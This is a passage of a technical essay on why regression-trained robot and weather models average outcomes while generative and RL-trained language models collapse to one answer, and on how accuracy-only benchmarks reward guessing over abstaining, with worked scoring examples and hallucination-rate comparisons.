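The argument about the obstacle still holds when the data contain two different actions for exactly the same observation. Pan and colleagues show that regression then averages the two, while a generative policy can learn both. In most robot datasets, however, each observation is unique and comes with one recorded action. A network can fit such data without averaging by going left from one position and right from another close by, though its output must then change steeply with the observation. In the kitchen task, regression policies even completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as generative ones, because the starting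 situations differed.

Generative policies trained on such data may also learn only one action per observation. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on an artificial task where every observation had four equally common kinds of valid action. They trained diffusion policies on 1,000 observation–action pairs, varying the number of actions recorded for each observation. With one action per observation, the policy memorised that action and never produced the other three kinds for that observation, however often they sampled. With 100 actions for each of ten observations, it produced all four kinds about equally often. A policy with one action per observation did just as well with 100,000 pairs, because it could then learn from similar observations.

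The same pattern appeared in a simulated truck-unloading task with four possible grasps. In ten samples, a policy trained on ordinary data always approached the same grasp. A policy trained on several recorded actions per observation reached three of the four. A robot that always chooses the same valid grasp may succeed, but if something blocks that grasp, drawing more samples will not provide an alternative.

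A robot policy's success is therefore weak evidence that it samples from several modes. *Physical AI* makes this point about ACT, which has a latent variable for different ways of doing a task. ACT's developers fix that variable at its mean during evaluation, so the policy's success does not show that it samples different strategies.

### Why weather models average and robot policies often do not

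Training with squared error produces blurred image restorations and, in most of the models tested, blurred weather forecasts. Sampled restorations and ensemble members are mostly sharp, but their details may be wrong. Robot policies trained by regression average different actions together much less than the standard argument predicts, at least on the usual benchmarks. Generative policies often repeat one action instead of sampling several.

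The difference between weather and robots is probably due to the amount of data. The exact state of the atmosphere never repeats either, so in principle a network could memorise one outcome for each starting state and never average. But Pangu-Weather learned from 43 years of hourly maps, each with about a million grid points at 13 heights. A single variable alone comes to about 5 trillion numbers, or 20,000 for each of the model's 256 million parameters. The network cannot store so many outcomes, so where the weather is unpredictable, it does best under squared error by predicting an average.

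Robot datasets are far smaller. Chia and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies trained on typical datasets are in or near the range where they memorise individual actions. With more data, a diffusion policy should therefore begin to reproduce all the modes, as it did with 100,000 pairs. A regression policy that could no longer fit each demonstration separately would move towards the average, and the collision with the obstacle would become more likely.

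## Whether to change the loss, the choice of output or the scoring of answers

A robot that averages two routes should pick one of them, while a language model that doesn't know a birthday should stop guessing. A remedy for one problem can make the other worse, and a model's predicted probabilities don't always show which problem it has.

### Two correct answers or one unknown answer

A model might give 3 and −3 a probability of 50% each in answer to two different questions. The first asks for a number whose square is 9, so both answers are right. The second asks which of the two numbers is on a card in a sealed envelope, so only one is right, and the probabilities don't indicate which.

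If a correct answer earns one point, an error costs three points and "I don't know" earns nothing, the expected scores are:

| Output | Square root of 9 | Card in the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| The average, 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 or −3 | 1 | −1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

If both kinds of question are equally common, a model averages zero points whether it always picks a number or always abstains. A model that could tell the two kinds apart would average half a point.

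Asking a model the same question repeatedly isn't enough to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned several correct answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same factual question as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge. But a model that has learned both square roots of 9 also gives incompatible answers if it samples 3 one time and −3 another.

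Asking about each answer separately helps more. A model that handles square roots correctly should give "3 is correct" and "−3 is correct" a probability of 100% each, which adds up to 200%. For the card, the probabilities are 50% each and add up to 100%.

Another method, from *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), is to train a model to predict a second person's answer after seeing the first person's. If people choose freely between two correct answers, seeing the first answer doesn't help predict the second, and the prediction stays at 50/50. If both people have looked inside the envelope, their answers must match, so the prediction jumps to 100%. The size of the jump shows how much the model didn't know. The method needs two independent answers to each training question, which most collections of text don't provide.

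The posterior hallucination rate of Jesson and colleagues also separates the two cases.

### Training a model to commit to one answer

Liu, Hu and colleagues suggest making models commit to one plausible answer, either by fine-tuning them with a penalty for implausible outputs or by using high-density regions to guide sampling. They leave both methods for future work.

The usual way to explain such "mode-seeking" training is to reverse the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let p be the true distribution and q the model's. Training with cross-entropy minimises the forward divergence, KL(p ‖ q), which averages ln(p/q) over real outcomes and so is large if the model gives little probability to something that often happens. The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), averages ln(q/p) over the model's own outputs, so it is large if the model often produces something that rarely happens.

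The difference matters when the model is too simple for the data. Suppose the true distribution is an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), and the model can only be a single Gaussian. The forward divergence is smallest for N(0, 10), which has the same mean and variance as the mixture. The reverse divergence is smallest for a Gaussian that almost exactly matches one of the two peaks.

| Model | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence | δ-hallucinations at δ = 0.01 |
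|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10) | 0.46 | 0.94 | 14% |
| N(3, 1) | 8.31 | 0.69 | 0.6% |

Reversing the divergence thus removes nearly all the implausible outputs, but the model also stops producing answers around −3.

This choice doesn't arise if the model can represent both peaks. Both divergences are then zero at the true distribution and positive everywhere else, so they have the same optimum. If the errors occur because the model can't separate its modes, a discrete choice of mode or a sharper score function can reduce them without dropping an answer.

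Reversing the divergence is also difficult in practice, because calculating KL(q ‖ p) requires the true probability of each output the model produces, and training data contain only examples. Developers who want to train a model on its own outputs therefore need another way to judge them, usually a reward.

### Reinforcement learning and lost diversity

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Many developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, so they maximise

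E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β),

because the objective equals a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π*). This kind of training therefore minimises a reverse divergence, with π* in place of the true distribution.

Rewarding correct answers need not reduce variety. Suppose the starting model has learned the flawed data and answers 3 with probability 57%, −3 with 38% and 81 with 5%. If correct answers earn 1, 81 earns 0 and β is 0.1, the optimal probability of 81 is about two in a million, while 3 and −3 keep their ratio of 60 to 40.

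But a small preference among correct answers can greatly change their optimal probabilities. If graders prefer positive numbers and give −3 a reward of only 0.8, its optimal probability falls to about 8%, or to about one in 33,000 with a weaker penalty of β = 0.02.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) analyse this effect in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They show that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the differences in reward, rather than the direction of the divergence. Under common settings, the optimal model tends to have one dominant mode even when all correct answers earn the same reward, because answers that were rare in the starting model stay rare relative to the others. They also found that small adjustments to the rewards could preserve several good modes, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce diversity.

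*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were more often right on the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when each model had many attempts. This suggests that training had narrowed the range of solutions, although the number of problems solved measures variety only indirectly.

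Making a model commit to one answer doesn't supply information it lacks, and can hide that the information is missing. If a model always outputs 3 for the card in the envelope, sampling it repeatedly will no longer reveal that it lacks the information.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues want to change how tests score answers. Most tests report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, and give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Any answer with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

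The Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares this to a school exam. A pupil who wrote "John Smith" whenever they didn't know a name would occasionally gain a point and never lose one. The post extends this reasoning to all of training and says that wrong guesses go unpunished. That is true of accuracy scores but not of cross-entropy, which is high when a model is confident in "John Smith" and another name follows.

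Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower (3 or 4 out of 10) than a fair answer with some hallucinations (5 or 6). In OpenAI's summary, they argue that adding a few tests of uncertainty is not enough as long as the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses.

Their alternative builds on an old idea, a penalty for errors. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L, then answering with a probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is positive only if

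p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

With no penalty for wrong answers, a model should always guess. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 raise the confidence threshold for answering to 50%, 75% and 90%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that answer from retrieved documents, uses a penalty of 4, for a threshold of 80%.

Here p is the probability that the chosen answer is correct, not the probability that the model gives to those words. For the square root of 9, p is 100% whether the model chooses 3 or −3, so it should answer however large the penalty is. For the card, p is 50%, so answering improves its expected score only if the penalty for an error is less than one point.

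Kalai and colleagues also propose stating in the question the penalty for a wrong answer, an approach they call an open rubric. The same model can then guess when an error would be harmless, as in a pub quiz, and abstain when it would be serious, as in a question about the capacity of a lift.

### The SimpleQA experiment

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues first used it to compare two OpenAI models without stating a penalty for errors. The older one, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. O4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each error loses a point, it scores −56 out of 100, compared with −5 for GPT-5-mini.

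When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's error rate also rose, to 76.7%. Only about one in eleven of its additional answers was right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

The main experiment tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If so, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The table shows average scores per question with and without this check.

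| Model | No penalty, not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

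The check lowers the accuracy of every model (first column), so a developer might reject it. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rates. The check cut errors from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, but only from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers also stated penalties of 3 and 9, and the check again improved every model's score. Without the check, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, even though the instructions implied that it should answer only when it was more than 75% confident.

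The gains in the third column are weaker evidence for abstention because they came from having a second attempt. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers replaced the check there with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The second column shows that the check raises scores under a penalty even if the question doesn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty also changes the models' behaviour, as GPT-5's score without the check then rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

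The check would work badly on questions with several correct answers. If 3 and −3 are both correct, and a model samples them with probabilities of 60% and 40%, its two answers differ 48% of the time. A judge that checks only whether the answers agree would make the model abstain on nearly half of its attempts, even though it always answers correctly.

The experiment also did not train any models. It shows which method the scores would favour, but not whether developers who followed those scores would produce models that hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state how serious an error would be, so tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use. The news site Maginative objects in *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* that the proposal would require many separate organisations to coordinate changes to the tests that dominate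 the leaderboards.

### Training models to judge their own answers

Other researchers put the penalty into training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to state a confidence p along with its answer. The answer appears only if p meets the user's threshold t, and the training reward averages over all thresholds.

The effect of this averaging is easiest to see if abstaining earns t, a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0, which creates the same incentives as an error penalty. Let v be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. With thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model earns v at every threshold below p and t at every threshold above it, so the average reward is

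pv + (1 − p²)/2.

If the answer is correct with probability c, the expected reward is pc + (1 − p²)/2. This is largest only at p = c, so the best choice is to report the true chance of being right. Doubling the reward and subtracting one gives v − (p − v)², which is one point for a correct answer minus the squared error of the stated confidence.

This is a strictly proper score, like cross-entropy, but it applies to the statement "this answer is correct" instead of to the answer itself. The optimal confidence is 100% for either square root of 9 and 50% for either number on the card, so the training distinguishes the two cases, provided the grader accepts every correct answer. If the answer key listed only 3, the same reward would train the model to give −3 low confidence.

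Training a model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt has proved harder. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), Wu and colleagues tried this and reported that their model did not learn to behave differently at different thresholds. Most other methods fix one attitude to risk during training, which suits some users better than others. *I-CALM* (2026) avoids retraining and instead uses only the prompt to describe the rewards for answering and abstaining.

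Training can also make a model too cautious. *CalibraRL* (2026), which studies answers based on retrieved documents, found many wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.8. The paper also checked how often other attempts at the same question succeeded when the model said "I don't know". A high success rate suggests that the model didn't need to abstain, so the paper's reward for abstaining depends on how well the model does on that question.

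### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model got wrong, answered partially or declined to answer.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

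These rates are not the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Combining the net scores with the hallucination rates gives approximate results for each model:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65% | 59% |
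| Wrong | 17% | 5% |
| Declined or partial | 17% | 37% |
| Score if an error costs 0 | 65 | 59 |
| Score if an error costs 1 | 48 | 54 |
| Score if an error costs 3 | 13 | 45 |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks higher only if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point. The ranking therefore depends on the user's needs, as Kalai and colleagues' argument implies.

A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's ranking, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A program that declined every question would score 0%.

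A model can also guess less often without getting fewer answers right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is not strictly comparable, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

Other measures give very different numbers. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and, a few hours later, 2%. Neither figure contradicts the 51%, because a hallucination rate depends on the questions asked and on whether it is the share of errors among all answers or only among the questions the model missed.

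Missing knowledge alone cannot explain the spread from 4% to 59%, because the rate covers only questions that each model failed to answer correctly. The models differ in how often they give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues hold that training after the initial stage could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some baseline rate is guaranteed and that scoring merely amplifies it. The low rates support the first view more than the second. The lower bounds for calibrated models don't rule out low rates, because models that abstain instead of guessing don't meet the calibration condition.

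Even so, 4% isn't zero, and Gemini 4 Carbon, at 11%, declined or only partly answered more than a third of the questions. It may have withheld correct answers to some of these, but the test can't show how many because it doesn't record what the model would have answered if it had guessed.
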